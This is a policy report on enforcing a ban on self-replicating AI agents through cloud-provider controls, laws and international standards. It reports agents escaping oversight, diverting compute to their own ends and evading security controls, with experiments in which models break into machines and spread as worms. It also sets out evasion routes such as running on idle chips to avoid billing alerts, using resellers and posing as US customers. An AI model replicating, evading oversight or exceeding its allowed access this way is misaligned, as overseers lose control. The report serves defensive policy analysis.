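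Miners are also easier to recognise. Mining produces characteristic traffic, which is how Alibaba Cloud's firewall could flag it, while a copied agent exchanges messages with an AI company, as many legitimate programs do. Mining software doesn't look for new machines by itself unless somebody has also made it a worm, so people usually have to find the accounts, and the police can arrest those people. An agent might find accounts on its own and adjust when a provider changes its checks.

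A complete replication ban also requires stricter enforcement than a provider needs against miners. The provider can accept some theft as a cost of doing business, and beyond some point it would spend more on catching miners than it loses to them. Thousands of undetected miners are only a nuisance to it, whereas the ban would fail if even a few agents went undetected. A level of enforcement that makes commercial sense against mining may therefore be far too low for the ban.

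### Security at neoclouds

The agents and thieves in these cases used accounts and machines belonging to a provider's customers, but an agent could instead attack the provider. After the Hugging Face incident, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned publicly that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. He predicted that the next agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to MindStudio. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defences considerably, and companies with strong security models to help them.

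The Hugging Face agents are weak evidence for this forecast, because they pursued test scores and showed little sign of seeking more chips. The mining agent in *Let It Flow* fits it better, because it diverted computing power to a purpose of its own. Sutskever's point about security has better evidence.

Nanos and his co-authors tested neoclouds from April to July 2026. They examined in depth 32 clusters of machines that 25 providers supplied for the tests, and gave many smaller services a lighter check. They had the same access as a customer and looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some of them for more than three years. They found that several providers had not properly separated their customers from each other. On some systems they could see information about other customers, who included banks, universities, AI labs and one country's national intelligence agency.

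In the worst case, a customer could run code on another customer's machines. The testers demonstrated this safely by attacking a second account of their own. Much of that provider's software was more than two years out of date, and the provider took months to fix the problems. Another customer on the same system was a prominent seller of inference from open-weight models, so a break-in could have exposed its customers too.

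The article doesn't say what proportion of the 25 providers had serious flaws, and its most alarming examples come from a few of them. SemiAnalysis also makes money by rating and analysing these companies. Before publication, every provider had confirmed a fix or the testers had verified one. The difference between large and small companies isn't clear-cut either, because even Microsoft's Azure ran one piece of outdated software in the environments they examined. Still, the testers used a customer's access and published information, and did not try to develop new attacks. An agent able to find new flaws, as OpenAI's agents did, would probably find more.

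The market may be making the problem worse. MindStudio cites the investor Sarah Guo's observation that many AI start-ups are moving into renting out chips, whatever they originally set out to build. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI labs protect themselves by renting whole machines, trusting nothing on the network by default and generally giving the provider only limited access to their systems. These measures protect the labs' work but not the provider's other machines, which smaller customers share.

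In August, Nanos and his co-authors were unsure how much AI had changed security, because the number of reported software flaws had not clearly risen in most of the data they checked. By the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, called the change the biggest in the history of cybersecurity. They list recent breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out computing power, and at Fireworks, which sells inference and whose breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. They connect attackers' growing interest in such companies to Anthropic's efforts to stop rivals from training models on Claude's answers. That explanation suggests thieves who want access to a model rather than AI agents looking for somewhere to run, but both would exploit the same weaknesses.

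### Why identity checks don't help when the provider is breached

An identity check controls who may become a customer, so an agent that breaks in bypasses it. What happens next depends on how much access the agent gains.

If the agent crosses from one customer's machines to another's, its copy runs under the second customer's name, as it would in a stolen account. If the provider later traces harm to the machine, it will find the victim's name in its records. The agent needs an account to start from, but any account will do, including a stolen one or a free trial.

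The victim may not see a larger bill either. Customers often rent AI chips for a fixed period and pay whether they use them or not. At one neocloud, Nanos and his co-authors could see how busy other customers' chips were, and many were idle. A copy that ran only on idle chips and stopped when the customer needed them would add nothing to the bill, so it would not trigger the spending alerts that can expose a stolen key.

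If the agent gains enough control of the provider's own management systems, it could start machines that belong to no customer account, raise quotas and turn off monitoring. A customer can hardly falsify billing records, but the agent could change them or prevent the system from creating them, so they would no longer be reliable. Staff may also be unable to shut machines down, since they normally use the same management systems to do so, but they could still cut the power or disconnect the network by hand.

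A breach therefore undermines all four roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for providers, because a provider that can't secure its systems can't be trusted to keep records, verify customers or enforce rules. A breach also changes who can notice a problem. The building's operator can compare the machines' electricity use with what customers are supposed to be running, and a neocloud's customers can check whether their own chips are busy when they should be idle. An agent inside the provider's software might falsify the chip readings, but it would have more trouble falsifying readings from an electricity meter that belongs to someone else.

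## Which laws require provider controls, and how far they reach across borders

China requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The United States proposed a similar duty in January 2024, for foreign customers only, but does not appear to have adopted it, and the European Union has no general requirement of this kind. A US export rule that took effect in November 2026 applies to data centres in other countries, but it targets Chinese companies that rent large numbers of AI chips, and a small replicating agent would be far below its threshold.

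### The identity check in the 2024 proposal

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require every US seller of infrastructure-as-a-service to write and follow a customer identification programme. It defines the service broadly, as any product that gives customers computing resources on which they can run software they choose. Free trials and single virtual servers count, so the rule would cover the $5 machine that a copied harness needs. i2Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, complained that the definition was vague enough to cover virtually any online service where users enter information.

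It is less clear whether companies that sell only inference would be covered. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* claims that they would be if foreign customers used a lot of computing power, but VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it benefits from a broad reading. Someone who sends questions to a hosted model doesn't usually install any software, so the definition seems to exclude these companies. If so, a copied harness would face a check when it rented a server but not when it bought inference.

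A provider would first have to establish whether the customer is a US person, which includes citizens, permanent residents, companies registered in the US and anyone located there. It would have to do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rule would no longer apply to the account. The provider couldn't simply take the customer's word, but it would only have to exercise "reasonable due diligence".

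The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer manages the account, with dates and times, which might later help show that somebody else had taken it over. It would then verify the customer's identity through documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. The proposal doesn't require a live face check or any particular document. Each provider would choose methods to suit its size, products and risks, so an agent could still look for the provider with the easiest sign-up.

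If the check fails, the provider follows its own written procedures, which could allow the customer a restricted or closely monitored account while the provider keeps trying to complete the check. That would be a reasonable compromise for a customer who wants a thousand AI chips, but a copied harness might run well on a restricted account.

Providers would keep the records for two years after an account is closed or last used. They would tell the Commerce Department every year how many foreign customers they could not verify and when they planned to close those accounts. The civil penalty for a violation could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

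### Resellers, training reports and bans

A US provider would also have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own identification programme, and send the department a yearly certification for each one. If the provider learned that a reseller was not carrying out its checks, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

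The proposal would separately require a provider to report a foreign customer's AI training run within 15 days of knowing that it could produce a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that it could, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, and a regulator could infer knowledge from a provider's wilful blindness.

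The definition of such models comes close to the subject of a replication ban, because it lists evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" as a dangerous ability. But only training triggers the report, so running a copy of a finished model normally would not, since that is inference.

The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce forbid providers to serve particular foreigners or anyone in a particular country, or attach conditions to serving them. The Secretary would need reasonable grounds to conclude that they were using US services for malicious cyber activity, which the proposal defines as attempts to compromise computers, networks or data. A ban would last up to a year unless renewed. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, which would give an agent enough time to move.

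### What the proposal would catch

| Provision | Effect on a small replicating agent |
|---|---|
| Identity check | Could stop an agent that opens its own account, unless it passes as a US person |
| Record of IP addresses | Might reveal that an agent had taken over a foreign customer's account |
| Duties on resellers | Extend the identity check abroad, but depend on the reseller's diligence |
| Training reports | No effect on a copy that only runs inference |
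| Bans on customers or countries | Apply only to cyberattacks, and take months |

The exemption for US persons is the largest gap. If Alice is American, the rule wouldn't apply to BobClaw's server, even if she had forgotten BobClaw existed. An agent with no owner could also pretend to be American. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that attackers would recruit Americans to sign up on their behalf, or invent American identities and connect from a US internet address.

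Other critics doubted that identity checks would achieve much even against foreigners. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the checks costly and ineffective at scale, and asked the government to revise or rescind the order behind them. The Chamber's members would bear the costs, but the objection about valid accounts is sound, and AI agents have already used accounts that other agents opened.

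The proposal includes an alternative that might deal with this better. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse. The provider would look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity details or unusual activity, and respond by, for instance, contacting the customer or suspending the account. The programme would cover American accounts too, and the department would look favourably on providers that joined a consortium to share what they learned.

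Kelly and Saade, in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, recommend that such a consortium use federated learning, in which companies jointly train a detection system without pooling their customers' data. The Institute for Security and Technology thought a consortium might eventually attract providers from allied countries. The exemption could weaken a replication ban, though. Monitoring meant to find cyberattacks might well miss an agent that paid its bills and attacked nobody, and an exempt provider would no longer have to ask who owned that agent.

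### What became of it

The proposal was based on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed at the end of his first term, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training.

In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the training reports. The earlier order remains in effect. In March 2026, Trump extended by a year the national emergency on which the order depends, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the order among the measures taken under that emergency.

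The comment period closed in April 2024. According to VOVE ID, the rule was still not final in May 2026, and nothing suggests the department has finished it since. Even a final rule would give providers a year to comply. American cloud companies can therefore still decide how much information to ask new customers for, apart from what sanctions and export laws require.

### Export rules that follow the chip

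The US government has moved faster on chips. VOVE ID reports that since January 2026, licences to export certain advanced AI chips to China have carried conditions on customer checks and remote access. These conditions bind only the companies that receive such chips, not the rest of the cloud market.

The larger step came in November. For years, the US had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the US position to official opinions from 2009 and 2014.

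The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence. Owners and operators must therefore check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

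According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule adds up everything that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, supplies to the companies concerned. An agent running on eight H100s would use about 1% of the threshold, a copied harness on an ordinary server would use none of it, and an unowned agent would have no headquarters.

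The November rule would hardly ever catch a replicating agent, but its design is useful. The 2024 proposal applies only if the provider is a US person or the servers are in the US, whereas the November rule depends on which chip is used, so it can bind a Malaysian company that rents a Malaysian data centre to a foreign customer. The bureau also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. A government could use the same method to require identity checks wherever restricted AI chips are rented out, but it wouldn't work for the ordinary processors on which a harness can run.

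This approach has political limits. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which the government had never enforced.

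The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address the same gap by adding control over remote access to the export control statute. This would give rules like the November one a firmer legal basis, but it would not create a general duty to identify cloud customers. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, but this would not identify who is using them.

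### Europe and China

European law regulates cloud companies mainly as possible victims of attacks and as hosts of illegal content. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, cloud and data-centre companies must manage their security risks and report serious incidents. The directive also requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify their customers' details, but it does not require this of companies that rent out servers. The AI Act puts its duties for the most capable models on their developers. The Cloud and AI Development Act that the European Commission announced plans for in 2025 was mainly meant to get more data centres built.

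The EU has made it easier to find out who is behind an account after an incident. Since August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence directly, normally within ten days and within eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can use these orders to obtain data for criminal investigations, but not to make a provider shut down a system.

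China comes closest to requiring a light identity check for every infrastructure account. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires companies to obtain customers' real identities before providing server hosting, cloud and many other services. Chinese customers have to identify themselves too, so an agent couldn't avoid the check by passing as a local. But legislators evidently expected people to help others get around the checks, because the same law forbids selling or lending online accounts and helping others pass real-name checks. An agent with money could look for the same kind of help.

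China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a nonbinding AI safety framework in September 2024 that warns of systems acquiring outside resources and copying themselves. A draft regulation from 2026 reportedly addresses self-replication as well, but it has no legal force until the government adopts it. Even then, mentioning the risk would not necessarily ban self-replication or impose duties on cloud companies.

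### How far US law lets providers look

The US Constitution would limit a government's power to make providers search for unowned agents. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines these limits for rules about AI training, and most of its analysis also applies to rules about replication.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A private company doesn't violate it by searching its customers' files for its own reasons. But a company that searches mainly to help the government may count as a government agent, and its search must then meet constitutional standards. Courts use several tests to decide whether a company acted as a government agent.

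The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court relied on that distinction to hold that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files. Lu argues that the 2024 proposal would be similarly safe because providers would report only the training runs they knew about. A law that made them scan customers' machines for replicating agents would be much more vulnerable. Providers could reply that they have business reasons to keep such agents off their systems, but Lu doubts this would persuade a court if the monitoring began only because a new law required it.

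Fourth Amendment protection also depends on which data the government wants. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu expects the doctrine to cover payment details, IP addresses and the amount of computing a customer buys. Encrypted files and programs are more likely to remain protected, though courts have not settled the question for cloud data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption by itself does not create a right to privacy.

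Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether police may open files without a warrant when a provider's software has flagged an account but no employee has looked at it. In the abuse-image cases, two courts rejected such searches because the police saw more than the company had. Two others allowed them, one because the software was reliable enough that the police learned nothing new. That argument would be weaker for a detector of unowned agents, since most of its flags would probably be wrong.

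Contracts also usually bar providers from accessing their customers' data, and Microsoft says it gives no government its encryption keys. A new law could override these promises, and a provider could rewrite them, but courts disagree about whether customers give up their constitutional protection by clicking "agree" on a company's terms. One appeals court held that people could still expect their emails to be private even though the provider's terms let it read them.

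The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make providers speak. Lu thinks the government could probably require them to report plain facts, such as who rented which machine. Requiring them to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously is legally riskier, because that judgment is an opinion. Forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple raised this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never resolved the question.

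Identity checks, billing records and usage measurements are the controls on the safest legal ground. A duty to report accounts with no verified owner would also fit within the legal limits, because whether an owner has been verified is a matter of fact. A duty to report "unsupervised AI" would require a judgement that providers can't reliably make. An unowned agent presumably has no constitutional rights, but a provider can't know that an agent is unowned without first inspecting the account, which may belong to somebody who does have rights.

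### One agent in three countries

Suppose an AI agent opens an account under a false name with a small reseller, in a country that doesn't regulate hosting. The reseller rents its capacity from an American cloud company, and the machines are in Germany. The agent starts several copies of itself.

No law in force today gives any of the companies a general duty to verify who the agent is. The American company treats the reseller as its customer. It can't serve people under US sanctions, so it may screen names against a list, but an invented name won't be on it.

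If the 2024 proposal were law, the reseller would have to verify the agent's identity, and the American company would have to make sure the reseller had a programme for doing so. The Commerce Department could require a copy within ten days. The copy would describe how the reseller checks its customers but wouldn't name them. To learn who opened this account, American investigators would need the reseller's cooperation or help from its government, and formal requests between governments often take months.

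Several companies and authorities could stop the copies much sooner. The reseller could close the account. The American company could switch off the machines or suspend the reseller, though suspending the reseller would also cut off innocent customers. A US court could issue an order to the American company, and German police could seize the servers. Each company can act under its own contract, but a court or the police needs a legal reason. The false name might provide one if the agent also used a stolen card. If the agent paid honestly and harmed nobody, there might be no offence to investigate, because no country involved bans replication. The country where the order is made would need such a ban before anyone could use provider controls to enforce it.

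Enforcement fails first at the reseller, the only company that deals with the agent directly and the one least exposed to American or German law. It fails again after the shutdown. The reseller has no duty to warn others, so the agent could open an account with a second reseller and be back on the American company's machines the same day.

If the owner of the servers isn't American, the 2024 proposal would not apply, because the servers are outside the US too. The November export rule might apply if the servers contained advanced AI chips, but only to large supplies for the companies it targets. Otherwise, only German law would apply, and it has no general identity check for people who rent servers.

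### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies build their business on such gaps. Criminals call them bulletproof hosts because they ignore complaints about their customers and requests from the police. They have served ransomware gangs and other criminals for years, which is some evidence of how a replicating agent might find a host that won't shut it down.

Zservers, a company based in the Russian city of Barnaul, rented servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. In February 2025, the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned it, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. Police could reach many of its machines even though the company itself was out of reach in Russia. Hosts like this want fast connections to their customers and victims, and good data centres are often in countries with effective police.

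Sanctions have worked less well against companies ready to change their names. The US sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July 2025. Aeza then moved internet addresses to Hypercore, a UK-registered company, which the US and UK sanctioned that November. Aeza set up the new company far faster than the governments responded.

These cases suggest that a refuge can be a company in one country with servers in a second and a front company in a third, and not only a lawless country. Each part looks ordinary by itself. Sanctions seldom put the host's owners in prison, but they make this arrangement more expensive because banks and network companies in the sanctioning countries have to stop dealing with the host.

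Such a host would be nearly ideal for a copied harness, since it provides cheap servers and doesn't ask questions. A copied large model would have more trouble, because a sanctioned company would probably struggle to buy many AI chips. An agent would also have to pay, often more than ordinary hosts charge, and trust a business that serves criminals not to take the money and shut it off.

Sanctions also require governments to identify a host and show that it helps wrongdoers. They can do this when a company advertises to criminals and ignores repeated complaints. A host that never asks who its customers are, but closes accounts when the police ask it to, would be harder to punish, and an agent could run there as long as nobody complained about it.

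### Banking standards as a model

Banks faced a similar problem, since dirty money also moves to wherever the checks are weakest. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. It can't pass laws, so governments write its recommendations into their own laws, and experts from other countries inspect the results. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list", and the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a blacklist.

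The lists have an effect because a bank that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account with a foreign bank, which will charge more, ask more questions or refuse if the first bank's country is on a list. Countries that want data centres could be pressured in a similar way, because they need advanced chips and few companies make them. The November export rule already includes a threat against countries that tolerate evasion.

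Two of the FATF's standards would help with the three-country example. The first lets a bank rely on another firm's identity check, but the bank stays responsible for the result and must be able to get the customer's documents without delay. A similar rule for computing would let the American company get the agent's details from the reseller when needed. The second, the "travel rule", requires banks to send the payer's name with a transfer. Resellers could likewise send a verified customer reference, perhaps a code number to protect privacy, to whoever runs the machine. The company could then recognise when the same customer was using two resellers.

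The standards' most serious known weakness concerns company ownership. In 2022 the FATF reported that about half of the countries assessed had the necessary laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively. This failure would help a self-replicating AI hide behind a shell company. Inspections also come years apart, and banks sometimes respond to the rules by dropping customers in poor countries, including honest ones. Hosting companies could likewise drop students and small firms whose documents are hard to verify.

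Even the US, which pushed for many of these standards, has been pulling back from some of them. In 2025 its financial crime agency, FinCEN, exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a government register. In 2026 it dropped a plan to extend its requirement to collect identifying information to much smaller cross-border transfers and to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal that would also change how often banks must collect the names of a business customer's owners. A compute provider trying to identify who owns a shell company would depend on the same kind of information.

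Enforcement is also easier in banking because it can still do some good years after a crime, when investigators can trace the money and sometimes recover it. By the time investigators had traced a replicating agent through three countries' records, it could have closed the account and moved its copies elsewhere. An international standard for computing would therefore need a contact at every provider who can switch off a machine within hours at a foreign authority's request, which the FATF doesn't provide. Governments would have to agree on whose requests to trust, and providers would need some protection against states that falsely label a dissident's website a rogue AI to get it shut down.

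## Replication on hardware that no provider controls

An AI agent can avoid provider controls by running where there is no provider. Small open-weight models fit on laptops, gaming computers and even groups of television boxes. In laboratory tests in 2026, agents broke into other, deliberately vulnerable machines and installed working models on them. If one new copy in five ran on hardware outside providers' control and nobody ever removed it, even perfect provider controls would only slow growth in the number of copies. Other measures could cover part of the gap, but some would bring back controls on developers.

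### Owned, hijacked and anonymously rented machines

Anyone who owns a suitable computer can run an open-weight model on it without asking a provider, so no company bills them for the machine or can suspend their account. Copies that the owner approves and supervises would not violate a replication ban. But the owner may lose interest and stop supervising them, and an agent with money could pay somebody to buy a computer and plug it in. METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring computing power in ways like this. The police could order the owner to unplug the machine, but only after learning that it existed.

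The owner of a hijacked machine doesn't know about the agent and would usually be glad to get rid of it. A neocloud that has lost control of its own systems is in much the same position. Criminals already hijack home devices in large numbers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control, had infected more than two million. About two-thirds were Android TV boxes, which are cheap devices for watching online video that have no built-in security or authentication.

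Some marketplaces rent out other people's spare machines for cryptocurrency without requiring renters to identify themselves. The company running the marketplace can still remove a copy by canceling the rental, and the machine's owner can do so by switching off the machine. Neither can easily keep the agent out afterwards, since it can come back with a new cryptocurrency wallet. If software matches renters with owners and no company runs the marketplace, as Moltbunker promised, only the machine's owner can remove the copy, and that owner is being paid and has little reason to look closely.

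Renting anonymously still costs money. If a gaming card rents for 40 cents an hour, an agent needs about $290 a month for each copy. A government could also require identity checks by the marketplaces, or by the exchanges where machine owners turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. These rules would extend provider controls to more companies, but when an agent runs on owned or hijacked machines, there is no such company to regulate.

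### Which models fit on which machines

The memory a model needs depends mainly on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter, at which 500 billion parameters take up a terabyte. Users can then round each parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

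| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | A cheap single-board computer with 4 GB |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| 744 billion | 372 GB | At least five such chips, so in practice an eight-chip server |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and some of its parts may stay at higher precision. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, installed a one-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits, its file took up 768 megabytes, compared with the minimum of 500. The model could control three household devices, but it soon reported switching on a garage light that doesn't exist. A model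 can fit on a machine without being a capable replicator.

A copied harness can run on almost any device, even a hijacked TV box, but an AI company can still refuse to sell it inference. Providers have the least control over copies that also include the model's weights.

Moving the weights is no longer much of an obstacle on a good home connection. Nokia Deepfield (2026) found that hijacked devices in North America had an average connection of 482 megabits per second in mid-2025, up 75% in a year. At that speed, 15 GB takes about four minutes to transfer and 372 GB takes about an hour and 45 minutes. The main obstacle to putting large models on home hardware is therefore memory.

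### Experiments on copying a model to another machine

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. In the team's earlier experiments, copying took about 30 steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. Because the agents didn't have to break into anything, these results are most relevant to hardware that users own, where an agent may already have all the access it needs.

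Palisade's agents had to break into target computers with four kinds of planted security flaws. An agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details, transfer the necessary files and start a copy of itself, which could then attack the next computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of OpenAI's models had risen from zero within twelve months.

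The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are closed. Installing a model weaker than the agent itself might not violate the Beijing red line. A ban would need wording that covers this case, or a closed model could start a population of open-weight models without violating it.

Qwen agents could copy themselves directly. A version with 27 billion parameters, which would need about 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one run, a Qwen agent moved through servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a working copy on each.

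Experts told Live Science that it was too soon to panic. The best reason for calm is that the planted flaws were easier to exploit than the defences of a well-protected company network, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the agents would perform against one. Palisade had also instructed the agents to replicate. Malware has copied itself between computers for decades. An AI system that must copy many gigabytes each time is also easier to notice than a worm of a few megabytes. One commentator, Casanova-Mazet, thought only the speed of improvement was "genuinely new".

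These are good reasons not to expect an outbreak on corporate networks soon. They are less reassuring for a replication ban, because an agent could look for the least secure machines, and millions of home devices are less secure than a company's servers.

### A worm that runs on stolen chips

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that supplied its own inference. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. When the worm captured a machine with a suitable chip, it could install the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to machines with such chips, so even a small device could host a copy of the worm without running a model.

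The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm placed working copies on 20.4 machines. In two runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps removed from the original.

The worm gained administrator access in 44% of attempts, and most failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan. But other copies tried the same machine again, and one success was enough. The worm then started a copy on 88% of the machines it had accessed, using deployment tools that the researchers had written because the model kept making mistakes without them.

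Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, so reaching half the network took about five days. WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, but computers with one particular update were safe from it. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its method for each machine. When given public security advisories, it also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public after its model was trained.

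The experiment is limited because every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had active defences, and each could reach all the others. The main runs also used a shared pool of chips, so they did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured chip. In a separate test, this worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it could work in secret, and notes that dividing up the network, patching and cancelling stolen logins would still interrupt its spread.

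Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls by AI companies would do nothing to stop such a worm, because it never needs an account. But it does need large chips, and a company that owns a few of them could guard those machines most carefully. If the worm found no suitable chip on the company's network, it would have to send its queries outside, and a firewall might detect them.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on a captured machine. The researchers had expected that software within its reach might fail, so they put the containment barriers outside the virtual machines. For a hijacked home computer, the only comparable outside barriers are its internet connection and its power supply.

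### From data-centre chips to television boxes

In experiments that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of the company's red team tested whether a replicator needs expensive chips. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they divided it among all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton.

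That is about 34,000 tokens a day. If a copy has to make 300 calls to its model to capture one new machine, and each call produces 500 tokens, the attack would take about four and a half days at this speed. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers expect a similar time, a day or more for each copy.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether models could carry out the steps needed to spread. A model with nine billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. To test the full process, they set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one. The worm had to find the other seven, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic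 says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

GLM-5.2 is too large to suit cheap devices. Small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Notes may also help. When small models left advice for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

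Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes his complaints that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman agree that the missing login makes their result an upper bound, and wrote that there was not yet "a full rogue replicator".

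Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model doing all this on real devices. His point about logins matters less, because the TV boxes in Kimwolf had no authentication either. The instructions don't matter much for a ban, since somebody could release such a worm deliberately, but they mean the experiment is no evidence that an agent would start spreading by itself.

According to Stanciuc, a network the size of Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, which would cost $200 an hour to rent at $5 per chip. With 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could run about 133,000 very slow copies. These copies would be poorly suited to developing better AI, and their equivalent of 40 chips is only a quarter of the 160 in Wijk's example of a ten-terabyte model. They could still run scams or look for more machines, and no company could turn them off.

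### How much removal would be enough

A simple calculation shows how the rented and uncontrolled parts of a population affect each other. Suppose that without removals the number of copies doubles every three days, which is within the range Zhou and Freeman consider plausible for small devices. Each copy then produces about 0.23 new copies a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3), or one every 4.3 days on average.

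If all the copies run on rented machines, providers can shrink the population by removing copies faster than they produce successors. For this to work, the average copy must last less than about 1.44 times the population's doubling time, or 4.3 days if the population doubles every three days. Hugging Face noticed its intruders in about two days, which would be fast enough if removal followed immediately. METR took three weeks to notice its stolen key, which would be far too slow. If agents on rented servers doubled every six hours, providers would have less than nine hours.

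Now suppose that one new copy in five lands on uncontrolled hardware and nobody ever removes it. The table assumes that copies on both kinds of hardware reproduce at the same steady rate, that a copy on rented hardware has the same chance of being removed each day, and that there are always more machines to move to.

| Average time before a provider removes a copy | Doubling time of the whole population |
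|---|---|
| Never removed | 3 days |
| 4.3 days | 6.7 days |
| 2 days | 10 days |
| 1 day | 12 days |
| Removed instantly | 15 days |

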